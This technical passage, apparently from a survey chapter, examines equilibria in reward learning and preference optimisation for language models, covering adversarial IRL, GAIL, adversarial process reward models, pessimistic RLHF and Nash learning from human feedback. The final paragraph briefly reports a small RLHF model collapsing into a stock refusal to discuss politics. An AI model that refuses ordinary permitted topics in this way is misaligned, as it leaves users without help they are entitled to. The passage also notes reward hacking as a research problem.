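The best reward function makes the demonstrations most probable. If $p$ is the expert's true distribution, that means minimising

$$\log Z - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)].$$

$Z$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. A Bradley-Terry comparison avoids this problem because its probability, $e^{r(y)}/(e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')})$, has only two terms in the denominator.

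A trained policy can stand in for the sum. For any reward function,

$$\log Z = \max_\pi \big\{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + H(\pi)\big\},$$

where the entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how varied the policy's responses are. Substituting this into the loss gives

$$\min_r \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)].$$

This is a zero-sum game. The policy is trained to produce responses with high rewards, while the reward model is trained to score demonstrations higher and the policy's responses lower.

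If the players can choose any distribution and any reward function, the game has a Nash equilibrium with $\pi = p$ and $r = \log p + c$, for any constant $c$. The reward model cannot gain by changing $r$, because the two averages of $r$ cancel when $\pi = p$, and the policy cannot gain because $p$ is its best response to this reward. The reward still distinguishes good responses from bad ones at this equilibrium, because the entropy term stops the policy from always giving the highest-scoring response.

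Suppose experts answer A 75% of the time and B 25%. The equilibrium reward for A is then $\ln 3$ higher than for B, the same gap as when 75% of annotators prefer A to B. But if experts never give a third response, C, the demonstration loss keeps pushing C's reward down, while comparisons between A and B leave it undetermined.

### A discriminator that contains a reward

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proves that guided cost learning, an algorithm for maximum entropy IRL, is a GAN with a special discriminator. Guided cost learning estimates $Z$ by sampling responses from a policy $q$ and weighting each by $e^{r(y)}/q(y)$. This estimate is unreliable if the policy rarely produces some high-reward responses, so the algorithm mixes demonstrations into the sample.

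An ordinary discriminator has to learn $p/(p+q)$ without knowing either distribution. But a language model can calculate the probability of its own responses, so $q$ is known. Finn and colleagues put it directly into the discriminator:

$$D(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}/Z}{e^{r(y)}/Z + q(y)}.$$

The network now has to learn only $r$ and the number $Z$. (They write costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) They then show that:

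- the $Z$ that minimises the discriminator's loss is the estimate that guided cost learning uses;
- at that $Z$, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the reward's weights equals the gradient of the IRL loss, if one treats the sampling weights as constants;
- the generator's loss equals its negative expected reward minus its entropy, plus a constant, if one adds the zero-sum and non-saturating generator losses together.

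At the solution, $D$ is one half everywhere, as in any ideal GAN, because the policy's probability $q(y)$ cancels the reward's contribution to $D$. The reward inside $D$ is still $\log p$ plus a constant.

This discriminator may also make training more stable. Finn and colleagues point out that its optimal reward does not depend on the policy. So if the reward network can represent $\log p$ exactly, a small change in the policy near the solution leaves the reward network's gradient at zero. The matrix that governs small disturbances then has a zero block, as in one-shot RLHF, so the two networks cannot rotate around the solution. If the reward network cannot represent $\log p$ exactly, the optimal reward can depend on the policy, and this argument does not apply.

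Finn and colleagues defend using a GAN here even though, when the policy's probabilities are known, one could skip the reward and train the policy to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, as in supervised fine-tuning. They argue that this maximum likelihood training can work badly when the policy is too simple to match the expert. It penalises the policy heavily for missing any demonstrated behaviour, so the policy may spread its probability across all the demonstrated behaviours and the bad behaviour in between. Training against a flexible reward tends to produce less variety but fewer bad outputs. They cite earlier robotics results as support and report no experiments of their own.

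### Imitation over many steps

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a more standard discriminator for tasks in which each action affects what happens next. Their method, known as GAIL, trains a policy $\pi$ to imitate an expert $\pi_E$ through the game

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; -\lambda H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi_E}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big].$$

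Here $D(s, a)$ is the probability that the learner, rather than the expert, took action $a$ in state $s$. The game is zero-sum because the entropy term does not depend on $D$.

Whether an equilibrium exists depends on how one describes the policy. Suppose a robot reaches its goal only if it turns right twice. One policy always turns right and another never does. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns right half the time at each step and reaches the goal with probability 1/4, whereas choosing one of the two policies at random reaches it with probability 1/2. The expected reward is therefore not linear in the action probabilities.

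Ho and Ermon instead describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. The possible visitation frequencies form a convex, compact set. Each member of this set corresponds to exactly one policy, and the expected cost is linear in the frequencies. In their general IRL problem, the objective is convex in the frequencies and concave in the cost function, so the minimax theorem applies. The optimal policy and cost form a saddle point, which is a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game. The proof covers finite state and action sets and cost functions of any form. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) likewise exchanges max-min and min-max only when the set of costs is unrestricted.

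Ho and Ermon used neural networks for both the policy and the discriminator in their experiments, so the theorem no longer guaranteed a saddle point. They tested nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 steps each. GAIL still almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance on the harder movement tasks. For a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset size they tried, whereas supervised imitation never got above 60%. Supervised imitation needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target with an arm. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

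GAIL's discriminator is less useful after training. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda = 0$ for every task except reaching, and training then ideally ends with $D = 1/2$ on everything the expert does. Finn and colleagues note that one cannot recover the cost function from this kind of discriminator, so users keep the policy and discard the discriminator.

### Language models that imitate demonstrations

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to language models. The discriminator learns to label expert responses 1 and the policy's responses 0, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning to get high scores. The game is general-sum, as in a GAN with the non-saturating loss, but the two models are trained toward opposite scores for the policy's responses.

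The evidence for the method is limited. In one test, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters learned to write positive film reviews for eight of ten prompts. Zhang and colleagues also trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and report that adversarial training outperformed RLHF with fewer samples (at most 570, against at most 1,632). That comparison used 30 prompts, and the RLHF version used a ready-made reward model.

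Chi and colleagues' text GAN, in which a student imitates a teacher's responses, is a more recent example. Its discriminator compares two responses at a time but still behaves like a GAN's. If the teacher's distribution is $p$ and the student's is $\pi$, the odds that $a$ came from the teacher and $b$ from the student, rather than the reverse, are $p(a)\pi(b)/(p(b)\pi(a))$. The best score is therefore $\log(p/\pi)$ plus a constant, which is the same for every response when the student matches the teacher. The best reward for human comparisons does not depend on $\pi$.

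A KL penalty changes the equilibrium of both methods. Suppose the policy maximises the score $\log(D/(1-D))$ minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a reference policy. The best discriminator gives the score $\log(p/\pi)$, and the policy's best response to a fixed score is proportional to $\pi^{\text{ref}} e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. Both conditions hold when

$$\pi \propto p^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\,(\pi^{\text{ref}})^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

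If the expert answers A 80% of the time and the reference model does so 50% of the time, the equilibrium policy answers A 67% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 78% at $\beta = 0.1$. The policy therefore does not fully match the demonstrations, and the discriminator's score settles at $\tfrac{\beta}{1+\beta}\log(p/\pi^{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant instead of becoming flat. This score still favours answers that the expert gives more often than the reference model does. As in one-shot RLHF, the developers' choice of penalty partly determines what the policy learns, but here the two networks respond to each other.

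### A generator of deliberate mistakes

A process reward model judges each step of a solution, rather than only the final answer. People find it expensive to label every step, so Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a generator to turn correct steps into plausible mistakes. An automatic checker compares each altered step with the original and decides whether it is really wrong. The payoffs are:

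| Altered step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's payoff | Reward model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Correct" | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | "Correct" | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | "Incorrect" | −1 | −1 |

The game is general-sum, because the two players' payoffs add up to different totals in different outcomes. Unlike a GAN's generator, this one cannot succeed by copying the real data, since it loses 1 for each correct step. The reward model therefore doesn't have to end up giving every step the same score. If it could judge every step correctly, it would be playing a best response to any generator. A generator that wrote only mistakes would then get 0, the most any generator could get against this reward model, so the two would be in equilibrium and the reward model would be very useful.

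But the payoffs as written also allow a useless equilibrium, in which the generator always makes mistakes and the reward model rejects everything. The reward model gets its maximum payoff because the payoffs count only the generator's steps, all of which are wrong. The generator can't gain by changing either, because it gets 0 for a mistake that the reward model catches and −1 for a correct step. In training, Juneja and colleagues avoid this by making half of the reward model's examples correct steps from the original solutions, which changes the reward model's payoff from the one in their theorem.

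The theorem shows that a mixed equilibrium exists when each player also has a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. There are finitely many token sequences up to a given length, so each player's possible distributions over outputs form a convex, compact set. A single language model already chooses its output at random, so "mixed" here doesn't mean a mixture of networks, as it does with GANs. One pair of networks could play this equilibrium if they could represent the right distributions. The theorem doesn't show that they can, because the distributions available to a network of fixed size need not form a convex set. A footnote acknowledges this limit and states that the paper doesn't claim to have found a Nash equilibrium in training.

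The paper's claim that regularisation guarantees fast convergence to a unique equilibrium is harder to accept. It argues that regularisation makes each player's payoff strongly concave in its own policy, but this is not enough in a general-sum game. In the earlier example where one player minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 2xy$ and the other $\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + 2xy$, each loss is strongly convex in its own player's variable, yet training moves away from the equilibrium. This also happens with the optimistic gradient method that Juneja and colleagues use, which adjusts each step according to how the gradient has just changed. Regularisation strong enough to outweigh the interaction between the players would fix the problem, but the paper does not show that its regularisation is that strong. The argument is also about policies, whereas training adjusts weights.

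The method looks more promising as a way of finding useful mistakes. On a problem about rolling a die, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000 steps, it correctly calculated the chances of success in two cases but averaged them equally, although one case was twice as likely as the other. This error, which gives 1/4 instead of 2/9, is much harder to spot. The trained reward model still missed some subtle errors, such as applying a theorem whose conditions did not hold.

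Juneja and colleagues used the reward model to guide four language models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average improvement of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, a reward model trained on data from a tree search, and 5.3 points on JEEBench. Their detailed results show smaller gains, about 2.3 points on a plain average of the published scores and between 1.2 and 4.7 points on JEEBench. On MATH500, which is closest to the training data, the new reward model was never better than ReST-MCTS and up to 1.8 points worse. The gains came from the other benchmarks, especially OlympiadBench (3.7 to 6.4 points). This pattern fits the idea that the generator exposes the reward model to unfamiliar errors.

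Replacing the optimistic method with ordinary gradient updates lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 85.2% to 79.2%. The drop suggests that accounting for the game helped training, but it does not show that training reached an equilibrium.

### A reward model that learns from its own scores

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses without new human labels. Their method, SAVE, adds an output to the reward model that predicts the average score for each prompt. SAVE labels responses that score above this average as positive examples and those below it as negative, and discards responses too close to the average. The reward model then learns to score the positive examples above the average and the negative ones below it. Meanwhile, the policy maximises its score minus a KL penalty, as in ordinary RLHF.

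These objectives are not opposed, but Wang and colleagues interpret the method as an approximation to a zero-sum game,

$$\min_\eta \max_\theta \; \mathcal{R}(\eta, \theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\eta$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the reward model and the policy, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward model's loss. They prove that an ordinary policy step also increases this objective if three conditions hold:

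- the step increases the reward model's average squared error on the policy's responses;
- the reward model's loss rises at least in proportion to that error;
- the change in the KL penalty does not cancel the rise.

Together, these conditions nearly assume the result. The first describes over-optimisation and need not hold while the policy is still improving. Even when all three hold, the result covers only one small step with the reward model fixed. That step only has to point in a direction that increases the objective, which is a much weaker requirement than maximising it. The paper does not prove that an equilibrium exists or that training reaches one.

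Even an equilibrium would not guarantee an accurate reward model, because the labels come from the reward model's own scores. Suppose the predicted average is 0, and the reward model scores a bad response at 1 and a good one at −1. Moving the scores to 2 and −2 lowers its loss from 0.63 to 0.25, although the ranking is still wrong. A GAN's discriminator cannot lower its loss by making wrong scores more extreme, because its labels are based on where each item actually came from.

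SAVE nevertheless raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, compared with 76.5% when the policy stayed frozen. This is some evidence that a changing policy provides better training data, but about two-thirds of the 0.8-point difference came from one benchmark, JudgeBench. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the comparisons, a new policy trained with the improved reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2%, against 51.7% with the original reward model.

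Small changes to the labelling rule mattered more than the policy. When Wang and colleagues replaced the learned prediction of the average score with the average score of the sampled responses, the reward model's accuracy fell to 68.6%. The learned prediction therefore seems important for keeping the reward model from reinforcing its own errors.

### Rewards chosen to be hard to exploit

One can also build a zero-sum game directly around exploitation. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* does this for simulators. An adversarial policy looks for the largest difference between its value in the simulator and in the real world, and the simulator's designer minimises that difference. For a reward model $\hat r$ and true quality $U$, the corresponding game is

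$$\min_{\hat r} \max_\pi \big|\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[U(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(y)]\big|.$$

If the adversary can use any policy, it does best by always giving the response with the largest error, so the reward model has to minimise its largest error instead of its average error. In control tasks, the simulator method reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most for the policy. The work proposes the same approach for reward hacking in RLHF, where measuring the errors would require reliable judgements of true quality.

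Pessimistic RLHF needs only the existing comparisons. Instead of trusting the single best-fitting reward model, the policy maximises its reward under the worst reward function that is still consistent with the data:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{\text{ref}}}[r(y)].$$

The set $\mathcal{C}$ could contain every reward function whose loss on the comparisons is close to the minimum. Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so the reference policy's reward must be subtracted. Otherwise the opponent could lower every score by the same amount.

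Suppose the reference policy always answers A, whose reward is 0, and the data are consistent with any combination of rewards in these ranges:

| Response | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| C | 1.5 | −1 to 4 |

Ordinary RLHF without a KL penalty would choose C. The pessimistic policy chooses B because B guarantees an improvement of at least 0.8. This policy and a reward function that scores B at 0.8 and C at −1 form a Nash equilibrium. A reward function that scored C at 4 would be an equally good response to a policy that always answers B, but the policy would then switch to C.

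The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the scores, so the reward functions with a low enough loss form a convex set. If there are finitely many responses and the scores are bounded, the minimax theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium between a distribution over responses and a reward function. The bound is necessary because the loss does not limit the scores of responses that are missing from the comparisons. As with GANs, the guarantee does not extend to the weights of neural networks, where this convex structure is lost.

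Unlike a discriminator, the opponent in this game doesn't learn to tell good responses from bad ones, and its scores at equilibrium are low by design rather than accurate. It also cannot correct an error that every plausible reward function shares. For example, if annotators consistently preferred longer answers regardless of quality, even the worst reward function consistent with their choices could reward length.

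## Where does learning from preferences have a proper Nash equilibrium?

In most of the games so far, a policy played against the network that scored it. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), two policies play against each other, and a fixed preference model judges between them. This game always has a Nash equilibrium, and adding a KL penalty makes that equilibrium unique.

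### Two policies and a judge

A preference model takes two responses to a prompt and gives the probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ that a person prefers the first. (The formulas here leave out the prompt, since the same reasoning applies to each one separately.) The preference for one policy over another is an average over their responses:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')\big].$$

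One player chooses $\pi$ and receives this probability, and the other chooses $\pi'$ and receives 1 minus it. The payoffs always add up to 1, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum. Munos and colleagues then add the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

$$\mathcal{P}_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi^{\text{ref}}).$$

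An equilibrium exists by the minimax theorem. Each player chooses from the set of all probability distributions over a finite number of responses, which is convex and compact. The payoff is concave in $\pi$ and convex in $\pi'$ because its first term is linear in each policy and the KL divergence is convex.

The equilibrium is unique because the KL divergence is strictly convex, which gives each policy exactly one best response. Suppose the first player used different policies in two equilibria. Because the game is zero-sum, each of these policies would form an equilibrium with the second player's policy from the first equilibrium. Both would then be best responses to the same policy, which is impossible. The same argument works for the second player.

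Both players also use the same policy at equilibrium. The game is symmetric, so swapping their policies gives another equilibrium. Since there is only one equilibrium, the swap must leave the policies unchanged.

The equilibrium is between two language models. The preference model is not a player, because developers fit it to human comparisons by supervised learning, as they would a reward model, and its loss does not depend on which language model wins. Counting it as a third player with a trivial best response, like the reward model in one-shot RLHF, is possible but adds nothing.

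### A cycle of preferences

This game is most useful when preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. The table gives the probability that the policy in each row wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
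|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Always C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Each a third of the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Without a KL penalty, the equal mixture is the only equilibrium policy. No other policy beats it more than half the time, whereas any single response loses to one of the other responses 2/3 of the time. The players have to randomise, as in matching pennies, but a single language model can do this.

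A reward model cannot represent the cycle. If annotators compare each pair equally often, each response wins as often as it loses, so the best-fitting scores are all equal. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so always answering A scores as well as the equal mixture. With a KL penalty, RLHF would return the reference policy.

Uneven sampling makes the scores differ, but the differences reflect which pairs were compared rather than which option people prefer overall. Pásztor and colleagues consider a dataset with no comparisons between A and C. The reward model would then put A above B and B above C, each by $\ln 2$, and predict that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. A preference model that can represent any pairwise probabilities doesn't have this problem, because its best prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how often that pair appears in the data. But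 if the dataset never compares A and C, it doesn't determine the model's prediction for that pair.

The equilibrium also changes more smoothly than the response with the highest reward. In a version of the cycle from Munos and colleagues, A beats B with probability $2/3 - \varepsilon/2$, while B beats C and C beats A with probability $2/3 + \varepsilon/4$ each. With evenly sampled pairs, B has the highest reward when $\varepsilon$ is slightly above zero and A does when it is slightly below, so a policy that maximises reward switches completely between them. The equilibrium gives A and B a probability of $1/3 + \varepsilon/2$ each and C a probability of $1/3 - \varepsilon$. A KL penalty would smooth the reward-maximising policy too, so the difference is largest without one.

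The KL penalty also weakens the guarantee that no rival wins more than half the time. Suppose the reference policy answers A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. With $\tau = 0.1$, the equilibrium policy answers A about 47% of the time, B 17% and C 35%. A rival that always answers C beats it 55% of the time. This is still an equilibrium, because always answering C would incur a much larger KL penalty.

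The policy with the highest average reward can lose most comparisons with another policy, even when preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and three responses have rewards of 0, $\ln 9$ and $\ln 2$. Suppose a policy must give the first response twice as often as the second. The highest average reward, 0.73, then comes from giving the first response 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3 of the time. Always giving the third response has a reward of only 0.69, but it beats that policy in 50 of 99 comparisons. This happens because a very high reward adds a lot to the average but can't raise the chance of winning above 1.

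### Learning the equilibrium policy

In the cycle, players who always switch to a best response never settle, because the best response to A is C, to C is B, and to B is A. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), therefore changes the policy gradually. Both players have the same equilibrium policy, so INPO trains only one policy, which plays against its current self.

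If $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$, the ideal next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1 - \tau/\eta}\; \pi^{\text{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\eta}\; \exp\!\big(\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t)/\eta\big).$$

The exponential raises the probability of responses that often beat the current policy, while the other two factors keep the new policy close to the current and reference policies. A larger $\eta$ means smaller steps. In the example with the uneven reference policy, C initially wins 57% of the time and B 43%. With $\eta = 1$, the first round leaves A's share at about 60%, lowers B's from 20% to about 19%, and raises C's from 20% to about 21%.

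Calculating this policy directly would require the win rate of every possible response. INPO avoids the calculation as follows:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Use the preference model to pick a winner $y^w$ and a loser $y^l$ in each pair.
3. Train the next policy to minimise the loss below.
4. Repeat with the new policy.

The loss is the average, over these pairs, of the squared difference between $h_t$ and a target of $1/(2\eta)$, where

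$$h_t = \log\frac{\pi(y^w)}{\pi(y^l)} - \frac{\tau}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi^{\text{ref}}(y^w)}{\pi^{\text{ref}}(y^l)} - \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\eta}\right)\log\frac{\pi_t(y^w)}{\pi_t(y^l)}.$$

$h_t$ measures how much the new policy raises the odds of generating the winner rather than the loser, compared with a blend of the current and reference policies. The target for $h_t$ is the same for every pair, even if the winner was only slightly more likely to win. But a response that usually wins appears more often as $y^w$ than as $y^l$, so the fit averages the individual results into win rates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected loss has a unique minimum at the ideal next policy.

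### What the convergence theorems cover

In this symmetric game, the duality gap of a policy is twice the amount by which its best rival's payoff exceeds one half. Without a KL penalty, always answering A in the cycle has a gap of 1/3, because C wins 2/3 of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of INPO's ideal policies over $T$ rounds has a gap of at most

$$\text{constant} \times \frac{\max(B\tau, 1)\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

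where $B$ limits how far the log-probability of any response can move from its reference value, and $D$ is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. Halving the guaranteed gap therefore takes four times as many rounds.

A second theorem covers the last policy, the one developers would keep. With a suitable schedule for $\eta$, that policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $32C^2/(\tau^2(T+1))$, where $C = \max(B\tau, 1)$. For $\tau = 0.1$ and $C = 1$, the bound is 800 after three rounds and falls to 0.1 after about 32,000. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a short training run.

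Both theorems treat the policy as a table with a separate probability for every response, and they assume that each round finds the ideal next policy. Neither assumption holds for a language model's weights:

- The loss is generally not convex in the weights, so training may stop before reaching the ideal policy.
- A network of fixed size may be unable to represent the ideal policy or the average policy. As with the theorem of Juneja and colleagues, even the existence proof may not carry over to such networks.
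- Each round uses a finite sample of comparisons.

Munos and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-MD, has a similar limitation. Its policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy, and the tabular version comes within a KL divergence of $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ of the equilibrium. For networks, they replace each exact update with a single gradient step. They also blend the two policies one token at a time, which gives a different distribution from blending whole responses.

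### What happens with language models

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. On held-out comparisons, the preference model agreed with people about 78% of the time, and the reward model about 76%. They then produced 13 policies, either by training for 10,000 steps or by averaging policies trained that way, and used a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the policies' summaries.

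The best policy used Nash-MD with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy. It beat the RLHF policy 59.8% of the time and ordinary self-play 59.2%. A policy trained only to beat the reference model lost to the RLHF policy 85.2% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment illustrates the method and does not establish that it is better than RLHF, partly because the two approaches used different learned judges.

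Their results also allow a rough test for equilibrium. On the regularised payoff $\mathcal{P}_\tau$, the best Nash-MD policy scored 54.7% against self-play. So, apart from sampling error, the self-play policy had a duality gap of at least about 0.09 and was not at the equilibrium. None of the 13 other policies scored above 50% against the best Nash-MD policy. That is consistent with the best Nash-MD policy being at equilibrium but doesn't establish it, because nobody trained a new policy to beat it.

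Zhang and colleagues ran INPO for three rounds on a model with 8 billion parameters. They compared it with iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on new responses, and SPPO, another self-play method. The table gives win rates against reference answers from GPT-4 models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for response length.

| Method | Judge during training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
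|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO did best with either judge. On AlpacaEval, it led iterative DPO by 14.1 points with the preference model and by 9.3 with the reward model. Preferences from a reward model can't form a cycle, because the model gives each response a single score. So much of INPO's advantage must come from something other than its ability to handle cycles.

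The experiment also departed from the theory. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight responses and trained on the best and worst, but the proof that the loss has the right minimum requires random pairs. The win rates are good evidence that INPO is a useful training method, but they don't show how close the policy came to the Nash equilibrium.

### More than two players

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to $n$ policies. Each policy maximizes people's preference for its responses over those of the whole group, minus its own KL penalty. Wu and colleagues argue that a single opponent gives too narrow a picture of human preferences, which may come from many kinds of annotators and conflicting criteria.

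Their basic update raises the probability of responses that beat the other policies on average:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y) \;\propto\; \Big(\prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} \exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathcal{P}\big(y \succ \pi_j^{(t)}\big)\Big).$$

Wu and colleagues state that if all players share one preference model, the average policy converges to a Nash equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. But if the policies also all start from the same reference model, they remain identical, and the update reduces to two-player self-play for any number of players $n$.

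In the practical version, the opponents are therefore past versions of the policy, with different weights. Another version uses several sources of preferences and has no convergence guarantee. Wu and colleagues report that their approach beat two-player methods on instruction-following benchmarks. This could mean that varied opponents make training more stable, even if they do not lead to a different equilibrium.

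### Should the second policy respond to the first?

Pásztor and colleagues object to the mixed equilibrium. When no response beats all the others, the Nash policy has to randomise, which they consider undesirable where users need consistent answers. They propose a sequential game in which a leader writes a response $y$ and a follower, after seeing $y$, writes $y'$ to beat it. Without KL penalties, this game always has a solution in which neither policy randomises, because the leader gains nothing from being unpredictable if the follower sees its response first.

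Suppose that 40% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The preferences still form a cycle: A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The Nash policy answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and no rival beats it more than half the time. The Stackelberg leader always answers A, because A's worst loss is the smallest of the three, and the follower answers C, which wins 60% of the time. If the three groups of annotators are equally large, the leader is indifferent between the responses, so the sequential game doesn't choose between them either.

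The follower is more useful when the user can ask for another answer. If the three groups are equal in size and the user's favourite is A, three independent samples from the Nash policy include A 70% of the time. A follower that keeps revising the previous answer goes through the whole cycle, so three answers always include A.

With positive KL penalties for both policies, and a reference policy that gives every response some probability, the Stackelberg solution is unique. The follower's best reply to each response is

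$$\omega^*(y' \mid y) \;\propto\; \omega^{\text{ref}}(y' \mid y)\, \exp\!\big(\mathcal{P}(y' \succ y)/\tau^F\big),$$

where $\omega^{\text{ref}}$ is its reference policy and $\tau^F$ its penalty weight. This reply does not depend on how often the leader gives $y$. The leader can therefore treat its payoff after the reply as a fixed reward for each response, and its problem becomes ordinary KL-regularised RLHF, which also has exactly one solution.

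The pair is therefore also a Nash equilibrium if the follower's strategy is defined as its whole rule for replying, because that rule is a best response to every leader and the leader's policy is a best response to the rule. So the disagreement with Munos and colleagues is mainly about whether the second policy should be given the first one's answer.

Pásztor and colleagues compared the approaches on a preference function built from five reward models, which scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (the last two favour simpler and shorter answers). The probability of preferring one response to another was the share of the five models that favoured it. For 57% of the prompts, preferences among 20 sampled responses contained a cycle. One network played both leader and follower, with a different prompt for each role. The RLHF baseline used RLOO, a reinforcement learning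 algorithm. The table gives average preference scores, where "Nash" means Nash-MD.

| Size of model | Leader against Nash | Follower against Nash | Leader against RLHF | Follower against RLHF | Nash against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50.3% | 59.4% | 61.3% | 65.6% | 60.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% | 69.0% | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% | 66.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |

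The follower clearly beat the Nash policy only with the smallest model. With the larger models, the leader lost to the Nash policy and the follower roughly tied with it, even though the follower had a first draft to improve and the Nash policy answered only once. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the leader might improve with longer training or a lower weight on the follower's loss.

The comparison with RLHF is less informative, because the smallest RLHF model collapsed into a stock refusal to discuss politics. This refusal scored well for being short and simple, and the RLHF model still beat the untrained model 59.3% of the time. A Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium would not prevent this kind of failure if the preference function favoured such answers.
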